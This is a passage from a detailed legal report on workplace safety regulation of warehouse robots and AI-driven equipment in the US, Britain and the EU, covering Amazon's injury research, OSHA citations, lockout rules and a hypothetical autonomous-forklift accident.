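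Both sets of figures rely on Amazon's records, which the committee also doubts. It accuses the company's on-site first-aid staff of delaying referrals to outside doctors, which would keep some injuries below the threshold for recording. According to the US Department of Labor, federal prosecutors in New York were investigating in December 2024 whether Amazon had fraudulently hidden its true injury rates.

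Amazon's internal research is more direct evidence about pace than any of these comparisons. In 2020 the company began Project Soteria to find out what was causing injuries. During the pandemic it had stopped disciplining workers for missing speed targets and had given them more time off, and the Soteria team found that both changes lowered the risk of injury. The team asked to make the changes permanent, but according to the Senate HELP Committee, senior leaders refused because they feared lower productivity and late deliveries. Two years later the team again linked speed to injuries and proposed a slower pace in the jobs it had studied. Amazon rejected that proposal too.

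In 2021, the team on a second project, Elderwand, calculated how many times per shift a picker could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury rose. The team also designed a way to keep pickers under that limit. Amazon tested how the limit would affect customers, then decided not to adopt it. The committee says pickers still far exceed the limit.

The committee's account has limits. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* notes that Senator Bernie Sanders, who led the investigation, is a frequent critic of Amazon. The 135 workers staff interviewed had come forward to tell their stories. Amazon handed over 285 documents and no emails, so the committee saw only part of the internal debate. Amazon says the more accurate analysis came from another internal team, which audited Soteria and attributed the injuries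 to workers' "frailty".

The effect of the pause in discipline is also hard to separate from other changes during the pandemic. Amazon's injury rate dropped from 9.01 in 2019 to 6.59 in 2020 and rose to 7.64 in 2021. That pattern fits the Soteria finding, but orders, staffing and sick leave were changing too. Elderwand is harder to dismiss because it produced a limit for one job and was the work of Amazon's own staff.

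### Citing a pace as a hazard

OSHA has no specific standard for repetitive strain, so an inspector who thinks a warehouse works people too fast has to use the general duty clause or a state equivalent. Washington State, which enforces its own safety law, was the first to try this. It issued Amazon four citations between May 2021 and March 2022, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon on trial*, a list of case documents kept by a coalition of unions. The last, for a fulfilment centre in Kent, carried a $60,000 fine for a wilful violation. Inspectors judged that 10 of the 12 work processes they examined there created a serious risk of back, shoulder, wrist and knee injuries, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022). The department concluded that the pace of the work increased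 the risk.

Amazon appealed, and after a months-long trial a judge at the state's appeals board threw out all four citations in July 2024. Amazon said the state had too little evidence that the pace was hazardous, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Says Washington State Injury Case Has Been Dismissed* (2024). A trade association's summary, Washington Retail's *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024), adds that the judge found no substantial link between the high injury rates and specific jobs. The board upheld the decision that October, and the state said it would take the case to superior court, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024).

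The judge's reasoning shows why the research is hard to use in court. Burtch and colleagues can show that injuries rise across many robotic warehouses, but an inspector has to show that a particular job at a particular speed is dangerous. A number like Elderwand's would help, but the committee didn't publish its full account of that project until two months after the board's decision.

In January 2023 OSHA cited Amazon under the general duty clause after inspecting warehouses in Florida, Illinois and New York (US Department of Labor, *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers*). OSHA later brought cases at seven more sites. The two sides settled in December 2024, a month before trials were due to begin, so no judge decided the federal cases.

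In its *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* with Amazon (2024), OSHA withdrew the ergonomic citations at nine sites. It kept one, for a line in Waukegan, Illinois, where workers sort televisions, and raised that penalty from $15,625 to $145,000. Amazon made no admissions in the agreement. The maximum for a single serious violation was then a little over $16,000, so the payment presumably reflects the whole settlement.

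The surviving citation is for Amazon's failure to put its own lifting policies into practice, including team lifts and the use of pallet jacks. Workers described a similar failure to the Senate staff, but they also gave the cause, which was the pace of work. If workers skip team lifts because they don't have time, more training in team lifts will not help much. Washington's inspectors made this argument in another citation, about delivery drivers in Sumner. The Columbian's *Amazon forced drivers to work at dangerously fast pace, WA regulator says* quotes their view that the pace made it "impractical" to follow the company's training. Amazon appealed that citation as well.

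The settlement's duties cover most of Amazon's US warehouses under federal jurisdiction. Amazon must keep a corporate team of ergonomists, name a trained person responsible for each site, assess each site's risks every year and let workers raise concerns, but the agreement does not limit how fast people work. Many clauses begin with "shall continue to", and Amazon stressed that the deal ordered no new controls, according to Phillips and Paulsen (2024), in *OSHA reaches largest-of-its-kind settlement with Amazon over hazardous working conditions*.

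The agreement also makes inspections less likely. When OSHA receives a complaint about strain at a covered site, it normally has to email Amazon first and wait up to two weeks for a reply. If the reply satisfies OSHA, it does not inspect the site or issue a citation. OSHA can skip this step in some cases, such as after a death, a hospital admission or an amputation, but strain injuries seldom lead to these outcomes. The agreement runs for two years from 18 December 2024, unless the parties extend it by a year or one of them ends it early. In a separate 2024 report, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, told OSHA to improve how it identifies and deals with ergonomic hazards in warehouses.

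In the settlement, however, Amazon lists among its safety measures algorithms that direct workers to pick and stow items between shoulder and mid-thigh height, where reaching strains the body least. The program that sends a picker to the next shelf can therefore reduce strain or add to it, depending on how it is designed.

### Quota laws

By the Senate committee's count, four states had passed laws by December 2024 that require warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and what can happen if they miss them. California's law took effect in 2022, and New York enacted its own at the end of that year. California also forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom or complying with safety law.

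The Warehouse Worker Protection Act, a proposed federal law, would require employers to describe in writing each quota, how they set and monitor it, and the discipline attached to it. It would ban any quota that keeps workers from following safety standards or using the bathroom, and the time allowed for bathroom breaks would have to include the walk there. Senator Markey reintroduced the bill with bipartisan support in September 2024, according to his office's *Senator Markey Statement on Senate HELP Committee Report* (2024).

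The ban on unsafe quotas covers only quotas that conflict with another safety rule, such as one about ladders. Since OSHA has no standard for repetitive strain, a quota of 450 picks an hour might not violate the ban, even if it damages a picker's shoulder. The federal bill would deal with this by requiring OSHA to write an ergonomics standard.

Enforcement has depended on what counts as a quota. In June 2024 California announced that it had fined Amazon nearly $6 million under its warehouse quota law. Amazon replied that it does not have "fixed quotas", and it has told members of Congress that it uses "target performance expectations". The Senate committee called this distinction a word game and printed a worker's photograph of a warehouse whiteboard with hourly targets for each packing job.

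Amazon's answer does point to a difficulty for these laws. Kiosks in some of its warehouses show workers how they rank against their colleagues each week. If a company disciplines whoever ranks lowest, each person's target depends on how fast everyone else worked that week, so nobody can write it down in advance. Software that adjusts each person's target during the shift would raise the same problem, because workers could receive an accurate description of the system and still not know how fast to work.

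## What US law requires of the employer

US safety law has no separate rules for injuries that software causes. The federal statute requires every employer to obey the general duty clause and to comply with OSHA's standards for particular hazards. Workers must follow the standards too, but OSHA cannot fine them. Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the handbook for its inspectors, the employer is responsible for its employees' compliance. In the forklift example, any citation would go to the warehouse company, even if the inspector blamed the manager who switched off the slow-down zone.

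### Proving a breach of a standard

Under settled law, OSHA must show that a standard applied, that the employer did not meet it, that employees were exposed to the danger, and that the employer knew of the condition or could have known with reasonable diligence. Employers who appeal go first to a judge of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal, and usually dispute one of these four elements.

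Exposure is often the easiest element to prove, because an inspector does not have to see anyone in danger. Under the manual, OSHA need only show that workers could predictably enter the danger area during their work, even on the way to a break. The exposure must normally fall within the six months before the citation. Pickers use the warehouse's aisles on every shift, so OSHA would have little trouble proving exposure. The company's best defense would be a policy that kept people away from moving forklifts, since inspectors should not cite an employer that communicated and enforced such a policy well enough to make exposure unlikely. A posted rule that pickers ignore when a jam slows their picking would not meet that test.

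Inspectors also decide whether a violation is serious, based on the worst injury they could reasonably expect. The likelihood of injury affects the violation's gravity but not this classification. Fractures and strains both count as serious harm. Inspectors need not establish exactly how the exposure could come about, so they could classify the warehouse's violation as serious without knowing whether the vision model or the routing software had failed.

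### Guards, trucks and the missing driver

Three standards apply most often to robots and self-driving vehicles. The machine guarding standard requires employers to protect the operator and others in the machine's area from hazards such as moving parts. It suits a robot bolted to the floor because the employer can fence it in, as the die-casting company did after the 1984 death. A forklift shares the aisles with people, so an inspector would probably apply the powered industrial truck standard instead.

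Nothing in that standard limits it to forklifts with drivers, but it was clearly written with drivers in mind. Drivers must slow down and sound the horn where they cannot see ahead, and the employer must train and evaluate them, but a self-driving forklift has no driver. The employer must still examine its trucks at least daily and take a truck out of service if it is defective or "in any way unsafe", which would cover worn brakes. OSHA could also argue that the near-miss log showed the forklifts to be unsafe, and that the company should have parked them until it found out why. Under that argument, the standard applied, the company did not meet it and the pickers were exposed, so the case would depend on what the company knew.

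The same standard requires customers to get the manufacturer's written approval before making modifications that affect a truck's safe operation. It is an open question whether a manager modifies the truck by changing a software setting. The rule binds the customer or user, so it probably does not cover the vendor's update, which the vendor made itself.

The standard's design requirements refer to an industry code from 1969, and an update is not expected soon. The federal government's July 2026 regulatory agenda moved the update to the list of long-term actions, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026).

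California dealt with driverless farm machines more bluntly. As the state's rule stood in 2022, a self-propelled farm machine moving under its own power needed an operator at the controls, with a narrow exception for machines that follow a furrow. That year the state's standards board rejected a petition to relax the rule from Monarch Tractor, which makes self-driving electric tractors. Inspectors can enforce such a rule without understanding any software, because they can easily see whether someone is at the controls. But it treats a tractor that detects people reliably the same as one that does not, and it keeps a worker aboard a machine that could overturn. The rule applies only on farms, so it would not cover a forklift in a California warehouse.

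OSHA has no standard written specifically for robots, but its website has guidance on them. An overview page there defines industrial robots as programmable devices with "variable programmed motions", which fits the automated machines in most of the accident record better than it fits a forklift with a trained vision model. Guidance does not bind employers as a standard does, though it may help OSHA show that a hazard is well known. J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists dozens of planned rules, none with robots or AI in its title.

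### Why a software stop is not a lock

The 1989 lockout/tagout standard applies when someone services or maintains a machine that could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. The employer must control the energy with an energy-isolating device, such as a disconnect switch that physically breaks the circuit. The definition excludes push buttons, selector switches and other "control circuit type devices", which send the machine a command to stop but leave its power available.

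A software stop is a command of this sort. It works only if every part between the command and the motor works and nothing else sends a contrary command. When OSHA wrote the standard, it feared that such devices could fail because of broken components, program errors, magnetic interference, electrical surges or poor maintenance, according to its request for information in the Federal Register (2019). Pausing a forklift from a tablet therefore does not satisfy the standard, even if the pause works every time. An emergency stop button doesn't satisfy it either, although one would probably have saved the dock coordinator in Washington State.

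The lockout/tagout standard has an exception for minor servicing during normal production, such as routine and repetitive adjustments, if the employer provides other effective protection. Employers can argue that clearing jams qualifies. In the forklift example, the standard may not cover the forklift. If the jam was on the forklift, the picker was arguably servicing it. If the jam was on a conveyor and the forklift was passing by, the standard would cover the conveyor but not the forklift that broke the picker's leg.

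OSHA has accepted a control-circuit system at least once. In April 2016 it granted Nucor Steel Connecticut a variance, which is permission to comply in a different way, for one task, grinding the rolls on a mill stand. Workers there used a trapped key, and only the person holding the key could restart the machine. Safety relays monitored the system, signalled faults to the operators and put the machine into a safe state if something failed. OSHA found that the exposed workers kept personal control over the restart and could verify that the machine was de-energized, and that the system accounted for everyone in danger before a restart.

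The driverless trucks that started moving in Western Australia would have failed at least the first test, because the operators beside them did not control the restart.

In its 2019 request, OSHA asked whether it should allow control circuits for more tasks and require a set level of reliability. It also asked how employers make sure that a robot's software is working safely and has not been tampered with, and whether the standard should cover that software. These questions are harder to answer for trained software. Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails, but a vision model's failures depend on what the camera sees, so a good record of detecting standing workers is weak evidence that the model will detect kneeling ones.

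Comments closed in August 2019. The July 2026 agenda scheduled a proposed rule for November 2026, but by early December there was no sign that OSHA had published it. The agenda entry, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, classes the change as deregulatory, describes the existing rule as an unjustified obstacle to innovation, and suggests that newer devices may improve safety. Lockout/tagout was OSHA's fourth most cited standard in fiscal 2025, according to Safety+Health. A proposal would not change employers' duties until OSHA made it final, so a software stop still does not count as lockout.

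### Regina Elsea and Ajin USA

The death of Regina Elsea in 2016 shows the legal consequences an employer can face for ignoring the lockout standard. Elsea was 20 and had worked for about three months at a plant in Cusseta, Alabama, where Ajin USA stamped metal parts for Hyundai and Kia. A staffing agency, Alliance Total Solutions, had placed her there. On 18 June, a sensor fault stopped the line, and her group entered the robot's enclosure without anyone locking out the machinery. The robot restarted and crushed her against another machine. Business Insurance's *Auto parts maker must pay more than $1M in worker's death* (2023) reports that she died in hospital the next day.

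Ajin had written lockout procedures and knew that the law required them. According to the Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, in the 15 minutes before the worker was hurt, employees entered robot enclosures at least five times without locking out, in front of supervisors who did nothing. Supervisors did the same themselves twice more. The company had known for at least two years that its supervisors were not enforcing the procedures effectively.

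OSHA announced its citations that December. The Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016) lists wilful violations for failing to use energy control procedures, letting workers into the enclosure without a shutdown, not supplying locks and not guarding machines properly. OSHA cited many of these violations instance by instance, which multiplied the penalties. It proposed $2,565,621 in total, including $2,515,737 for Ajin. The head of OSHA, David Michaels, also blamed Hyundai and Kia, whose production targets often kept suppliers' workers on the job six or seven days a week. Michaels had met the carmakers' managers in Korea the year before to warn them, but OSHA cited neither company.

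The criminal case ended first. Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout standard, and in November 2020 a federal court sentenced it to pay a $500,000 fine, the statutory maximum, and $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate. The court also put the company on probation for three years, with weekly inspections, an outside auditor and a way for workers to report dangers anonymously.

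This federal offence requires a wilful breach of a standard, rule or order that caused a worker's death. Breaking the general duty clause is not enough, so if an AI system creates a hazard that no standard covers, the employer may face a civil fine but not this charge, even if someone dies. The charge is also unavailable when the worker survives, as the picker did.

Ajin fought the civil citations for years, partly by alleging that OSHA was biased against Koreans, a claim the commission rejected. In February 2023 one of the commission's judges upheld most of the violations. The Department of Labor put the resulting penalties at more than $1.3 million, while Business Insurance reported $1,072,498. Either figure is roughly half of what OSHA had proposed. In *Secretary of Labor v. Joon, LLC, d/b/a Ajin USA*, the commission then asked both sides for briefs on whether the judge had been wrong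 to classify eight items as wilful and to rely on the criminal plea agreement in doing so.

The robot in this case was an ordinary automated machine, and its software mattered very little to the proof. OSHA could show what the company knew because people had watched from beside the enclosure.

### Staffing agencies, contractors and vendors

OSHA also cited Alliance and a second agency, Joynus Staffing, for two serious violations each, because they had not used lockout procedures or made sure their workers had locks. Their share of the proposed penalties was $49,884, or $12,471 per violation. A staffing agency therefore keeps its own duties when it supplies temporary workers to someone else's factory. OSHA was still taking this approach in November 2026, when it proposed $351,120 in penalties after two workers injured their arms cleaning the same conveyor belt at a New Jersey bakery. The headline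 of Occupational Health & Safety's *Bakery and Staffing Agency Face Fines After Injuries* (2026) refers to both employers.

OSHA decides whose employee someone is mainly by looking at who controls how the person does the work. Who pays the wages cannot be the deciding factor. If the picker came from an agency but took every instruction from the warehouse's software, the warehouse looks like an employer, since it chose the software and set the targets. The manual's test does not settle the question if the software vendor sets the pace for its customers' workers.

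On a site with several employers, OSHA can cite more than one of them for the same breach of a standard, including an employer that created a danger to another firm's workers. Under the narrower general duty clause, OSHA cannot cite an employer for creating or controlling a hazard if none of its own employees were exposed, according to Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause*. The clause therefore doesn't cover a vendor that sends an update from another state and has nobody in the warehouse. To cite that vendor under a standard, OSHA would have to persuade a judge that a company working remotely was an employer on the site.

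Chemical makers must classify the hazards of what they sell, and OSHA can cite them for failing to do so even if none of their own workers were exposed. No OSHA standard puts a similar duty on firms that sell vision models or routing software, and an injured worker who blames one of those firms has to sue it.

### The general duty clause

When no standard addresses a hazard, OSHA can use the general duty clause. Mondaq's *OSH Law Primer Part IV The General Duty Clause* lists what the government must prove: a hazard existed, the employer or its industry recognised it, it was likely to cause serious physical harm, and there was a feasible way to remove or materially reduce it. These elements are settled, but how each one applies to the forklift is open to argument.

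| Element | OSHA's evidence | The warehouse's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard | Forklifts at full speed in aisles where people kneel | The forklifts detect people, so full speed is safe |
| Recognition | The near-miss log, and the slow-down zone itself | The logged incidents did not involve kneeling people |
| Serious harm | A forklift's weight, and a broken leg | Little to dispute |
| A feasible fix | Switching the zone back on | The false stops made the zone useless, or dangerous |

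The wording of the hazard affects what OSHA must prove. If the hazard is described as "an unreliable AI system," OSHA would have to prove something about the software's internal workings. An inspector can measure speed in a shared aisle, and describing the hazard that way leads directly to a remedy.

OSHA often has the most trouble proving the last element, that a feasible fix existed. In 2012 a judge threw out a citation against Otis Elevator after OSHA argued that workers should have locked out the elevator controls. According to Safety News Alert's *General duty clause violation or unpreventable employee misconduct*, nobody was working on either elevator when the injury happened and neither had started unexpectedly, so OSHA had not shown that lockout was a feasible fix. The warehouse could make a similar argument if OSHA blamed the vendor's update and proposed more testing, because OSHA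 would have to show that the extra tests would probably have caught the problem. OSHA could more easily show that a slower forklift needs less room to stop.

*Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (Federal Register, 2025) proposes to narrow OSHA's interpretation of the clause. The proposal draws on a 2014 case in which a federal appeals court upheld a citation against SeaWorld for letting trainers get too close to orcas during shows. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, argued in dissent that Congress had not authorised OSHA to remake sports and entertainment. OSHA now provisionally agrees, and also cites later Supreme Court decisions that require clear authority from Congress before an agency decides questions of great national significance.

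Under the proposal, OSHA could not cite a hazard if the risky activity is integral to a "professional or performance-based occupation" and nobody could remove the hazard without fundamentally altering the activity. OSHA has in mind athletes, stunt performers and animal trainers, and smaller numbers of others such as journalists and recreation workers. It estimates that the change would affect about 1,500 employees at 514 employers, based on a guess of three affected employees each. The notice gives improper use of forklifts as an example of a hazard the clause would still cover, so the warehouse would not benefit from the change.

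The drafting raises a concern for other industries because the list of sectors is only illustrative and OSHA left the key terms undefined, although it asked whether it should define them. An employer might one day argue that a fast pace is integral to a delivery job, but that argument would be weak because workers can make deliveries more slowly. The proposal drew 865 comments, and OSHA scheduled hearings on it and other proposals starting 19 August 2026. There was no sign of a final rule by early December.

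### What the employer knew

Both kinds of case depend on what the employer knew. Under settled law, a supervisor's knowledge normally counts as the employer's. The employer doesn't need to know that it is breaking the law, only that the dangerous condition exists.

Courts disagree about whether a supervisor's knowledge of his own safety breach counts as the company's knowledge. In *ComTran Group*, a 2013 case about a supervisor who was digging in an unprotected trench, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama held that OSHA could not simply attribute his knowledge to the company. OSHA had to show more, such as lax supervision that made the breach foreseeable. The warehouse might cite that decision to argue that it should not be held to know what its manager knew. It would struggle to make that argument if it had let managers change the zones as they saw fit, because the manager would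 then have been following company practice.

The near-miss log is good evidence that the warehouse recognised the hazard. Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* reports that OSHA's manual accepts near-miss reports, company memos, injury logs and formal complaints as evidence of recognition, but not offhand remarks. The manual also counts corrective action that the employer did not keep up. The slow-down zone fits this closely, because the warehouse created it to address the danger of fast forklifts near people and then switched it off.

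The law on alerts from AI cameras is less settled. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, warns in *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026) that plaintiffs could use repeated alerts about one spot to show that a company knew of a hazard and tolerated it. If the company had muted the alerts to reduce "noise", plaintiffs might call that wilful blindness. The firm is predicting what lawyers will argue, mostly in damages suits, and cites no ruling that accepts these arguments. But OSHA would probably look at the same data. Douglas Parker, who led the agency under President Biden, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of the Hon. Douglas L. Parker* (2026) that OSHA must decide what an employer knew before issuing a citation over an AI hazard. He said that decision would have to take into account the system's data and how the employer used them.

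The argument is strongest where a person saw the alerts. A manager who dismisses the same warning every day for a month knows about it in the ordinary sense. One unread alert among hundreds in a shift is much weaker evidence, because cameras also flag things that aren't dangerous. The false stops in the forklift example could support either side. If someone checked them and found empty aisles, they are weak evidence of danger to people. If nobody checked, some may have been correct detections of a picker the manager never saw, and the company could have found out.

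An employer that installs cameras may therefore be easier to prosecute than one that doesn't. OSHA can also rely on what the industry recognises or what a diligent employer would have discovered, which narrows the difference. Morgan Lewis adds that an employer isn't excused when the system fails to flag a hazard, because the duty to find hazards stays with the employer.

It is harder to say what an employer knows when the supervisor is software. Suppose the program that assigns the pickers' work records repeated emergency braking in one aisle and keeps sending people there. If a human supervisor did this, the law would treat the company as knowing about the braking, because the company gave the supervisor authority. The law does not treat a program as a person who can know things, and no settled rule extends this treatment to software.

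OSHA may be able to rely on the forklifts' braking records, which belong to the employer, because a company that looked at them could have known about the danger. This seems the better route because it depends on what people at the company should have read, not on what the software understood. It works less well if the vendor holds the records and the warehouse has no right to see them. OSHA would then have to argue that a diligent employer would have insisted on access before using the forklifts around its staff, and that argument is untested.

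Software records alone are unlikely to prove a wilful violation, which requires intentional disregard of the law or plain indifference to safety. To prove one at the warehouse, OSHA would probably also need evidence of why the manager switched off the zone. Wilful violations can carry much higher penalties. In a lockout case after a mill worker's death, the proposed penalties were $14,502 for one citation and $145,027 for the wilful one, according to SAFTENG's *OSHRC affirms LOTO Citations in mill worker’s death*. The employer disputed both its knowledge and the wilful label.

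An employer can still avoid liability for a proven violation by showing unpreventable employee misconduct. It has to prove that it had a work rule that would have prevented the violation, told employees about the rule, looked for breaches and enforced the rule when it found them. Ajin could hardly have met this test, since its supervisors watched the breaches and joined in. The warehouse might try the defence if the picker broke a rule against kneeling in an aisle. Its own software could undermine the claim if it counted time spent waiting for a colleague to stop the forklifts as idle time.

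The employee misconduct defence has no established equivalent for machines. It excuses an employer whose employee chose to disobey a rule that the employer had seriously tried to enforce, and a forklift is equipment that the employer decided to use. A lawyer could still build an analogy in which limits on what the software may do replace the work rule, testing and monitoring replace supervision, and a prompt shutdown replaces discipline. The warehouse could also use that evidence without a new defence. If it had tested how the updated forklifts responded to kneeling people, watched them afterwards and found nothing wrong, it could argue that it did not know of the danger and could not have known. OSHA bears the burden of proof on that question, but not on the misconduct defence.

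## Duties in Britain, the European Union and Australia

Safety law in Britain, the European Union and Australia starts from a general duty to manage risk, which an employer can breach without noticing the danger. British prosecutors usually don't have to prove what the warehouse company knew or could have known. OSHA does have to prove this in the United States, which is difficult when the evidence is in software records. Britain, the European Union and Australia differ in how much they add to the general duty for software and in who bears the burden of proof.

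### Britain: exposure to risk

Two general duties in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* cover almost everyone an employer could harm. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health and safety of their employees, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 requires them, with the same qualification, to run their business without exposing other people to risks. An agency picker comes under one section or the other, so British prosecutors have less reason than OSHA to argue about who employs the picker.

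English judges explained the "reasonably practicable" test in a 1949 coal-mining case. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may stop only where these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

A case about a gate shows how little this leaves for the prosecution to prove. In April 2006 a nine-year-old boy was visiting his grandparents in a new block of flats with heavy, electrically powered steel gates. Pedestrians opened the gates from inside by pressing a button on the inner face of one pillar. When the gates were closed, a child in the street could lean through the 160-millimetre gap between the gate and the pillar and press the button. The boy did this, and as the gates opened, the gap shrank to about 110 millimetres and the gate crushed him against the pillar.

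Prosecutors charged three companies, including EGS, a small firm that had fitted the electronic components. The trial judge threw out the section 3 charge against EGS because he thought the prosecution had to prove that a reasonable company would have appreciated the risk and that the firm's conduct was connected to the accident. In *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009), the Court of Appeal held that the prosecution had to prove only that EGS exposed people to a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful. It did not have to prove that anyone could have foreseen the risk or that EGS caused the accident. The ruling let the trial continue but did not decide whether EGS was guilty.

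EGS had evidence that might have helped it in an American case. The managing director of a company in the largest group supplying gate equipment accepted that installers commonly put the button there, and no standard prohibited it. EGS's director had seen the gap and not recognised it as a hazard. But the judges saw no reason to think the practice of putting the button there extended to gates with a gap a child could lean through, and they left the question of risk to the jury.

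The Court of Appeal defined risk as a present potential danger, whether or not people recognise it. It took this definition from a 1993 ruling against the Science Museum in London over bacteria in the museum's cooling towers. The prosecution in that case did not have to prove that any passer-by had breathed in the bacteria.

An injury still makes the prosecutor's job easier. In a 2008 decision that the *EGS* judges followed, Lord Hope wrote that when someone is injured at work "the facts will speak for themselves", at least to begin with. Where no one has been injured, prosecutors must identify the particular risk and prove how the employer fell short. The picker's broken leg would therefore be much of the prosecutors' evidence. If the forklift had only come close, they would have to build the case from the near-miss log.

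Once the prosecution has proved exposure, section 40 of the Act requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The employer has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, whereas the prosecution must meet the higher criminal standard. Foreseeability can become relevant again at this stage, because an employer may argue that nobody could have predicted the accident.

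When nobody can explain a trained model's behaviour, the missing explanation may weaken the defence in Britain, whereas in the United States it weakens OSHA's case if OSHA has blamed the software. A British warehouse operator that can't explain why its forklift failed to stop will struggle to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. It could still succeed if it had tested the update thoroughly, kept the slow-down zone on and acted on the near misses. In the forklift example, the operator had switched off the slow-down zone, which it had already paid for.

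Section 3 could also apply to the software vendors. EGS had worked on one part of a gate that another firm had built, and the boy had no connection with EGS. By the same reasoning, a prosecutor could charge the vision model's vendor with exposing the pickers to risk through its update, although it employs none of them. A vendor with no British business would be harder to prosecute, because the Act's general duties apply within Great Britain. The Act also puts duties on those who design and supply articles for use at work, but it is uncertain whether software sold on its own is an "article".

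### British rules on equipment, and the fines

*The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* add more specific duties. Their general provisions do not mention AI, but several suit a driverless forklift better than the American truck standard does, because they concern control systems rather than the driver's conduct.

Employers must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that control systems are safe. When choosing a system, they must also allow for the ways it is likely to fail or fall short in the conditions where they plan to use it. In a warehouse where pickers kneel to clear jams, a vision model that often missed people near the floor would be a poor choice, even if it detected standing adults almost perfectly.

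The regulations require employers to keep equipment in efficient working order, with no "reasonably practicable" qualification. If worn brakes caused the collision, the warehouse could be in breach even if it had inspected them diligently. Anyone who manages the use of equipment must also have information on foreseeable abnormal situations and on conclusions drawn from experience with it. The manager who switched off the slow-down zone should therefore have known what the company had learned from the near misses.

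Guards and protection devices for dangerous parts of machinery must not be "easily bypassed or disabled". This rule might not cover the slow-down zone, even though the wording seems to fit it, because a court might not accept that a whole moving vehicle is a dangerous part.

The law normally requires a deliberate action on a control to start a machine, but it exempts restarts that are part of an automatic device's normal cycle. The exemption probably covers a forklift that moves off by itself once its path is clear, like the one that killed the dock coordinator in Washington State. Another regulation partly fills this gap by requiring appropriate measures to ensure that anyone in danger from a machine's starting has enough time and suitable means to get clear. A person kneeling under raised forks may have neither.

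Fines in Britain can be far higher than in the United States. Under the Sentencing Council's guideline, a court considers the harm the breach risked and how likely it was, then the company's culpability and turnover. A forklift can kill, so the warehouse's breach would probably fall in the most serious class of harm risked, even though the picker only broke a leg. Suppose the court found that death was moderately likely, and that culpability was high because the company had ignored earlier warnings. The starting point would be £1.1 million for a large company, within a range of £550,000 to £2.9 million, and £54,000 for the smallest companies. In the American mill case described earlier, the proposed penalty for the wilful citation was $145,027.

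The picker's own conduct would do little to reduce the fine. Under the guideline, victims' actions are unlikely to count as contributing to the harm, because employers must protect workers who are foreseeably careless of their own safety.

### The British regulator's approach to AI

HSE has no separate regime for AI. In its current statement, it argues that the 1974 Act applies to any technology because it sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. HSE therefore requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects workplace health and safety, with controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. Those controls should also cover cyber security threats. HSE also regulates the design and supply of workplace machinery, so it can investigate the maker of a forklift as well as the company that runs it.

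The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wants AI risk to stop being novel, so that employers manage it like any other risk. This is a sensible aim, but employers judge what is reasonably practicable partly by industry standards, and HSE says benchmarks for AI are still developing. No benchmark yet specifies how many images of kneeling people a warehouse should test an update on. After an accident, a court would have to decide that with the help of expert witnesses.

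In the version of the statement dated 31 December 2025, HSE promised only to keep developing its approach. The latest version sets out work for 2026/27, including new guidance on how safety law applies to AI. HSE also plans to research how handing mental tasks to AI affects people's performance in major hazard industries. This research is relevant to workers who stop checking for a danger because a system is supposed to do it. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes an HSE review of about 250 cases of AI in use or development, with control of autonomous vehicles and robots among its four main areas.

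### The European Union: assessing every risk

British employers' duty to assess risks came largely from EU law and remained after Britain left the EU. The EU's 1989 Framework Directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect related to the work. They must avoid risks where they can, evaluate the ones they can't avoid, and combat risks at source. Directives bind governments, which write them into national law, so an inspector in Germany, for example, enforces German rules.

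In 2001 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Italy because its law required employers to assess only certain kinds of risk. The directive requires them to assess all risks, and the court observed that risks change continually as working conditions develop. The warehouse's assessment from when it bought the forklifts would therefore not be enough after an update changed how they detect people.

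Two of the directive's provisions suit software well, although the law dates from 1989. Employers must consult workers about the safety consequences of introducing new technologies. They must also adapt work to the individual, particularly to ease monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate, which describes much of what pickers do at a robotic station. But this second provision sets no numerical limit, so an inspector who thinks 450 picks an hour is too many would still need evidence about that job at that speed, as Washington State's inspectors did.

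The European Commission took Britain to court, arguing that the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" made it too easy for employers to avoid their duties under the directive. In 2007 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. It held that the directive does not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording failed to meet the directive's requirements.

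### The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

The EU also regulates machines through its Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027 and applies directly in every member state. It mainly binds manufacturers, importers and distributors. It covers new products placed on the market from that date, so a forklift already in use in a warehouse stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it.

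Under the Regulation, a safety component can be digital, including software sold on its own. Components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function are in the strictest category, as are machines with such systems built in. An independent body must assess them before sale, whereas makers of ordinary machines can often assess their own products.

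The phrase "self-evolving" plainly covers a system that keeps learning in use, but it may not cover the forklift's vision model, which the vendor trains, freezes and replaces with a new version every few months. A narrow reading would exclude the model because it does not change by itself in the warehouse, while a broad reading would include any safety function learned from data. The broad reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, since a frozen model can miss a kneeling person just as a changing one can.

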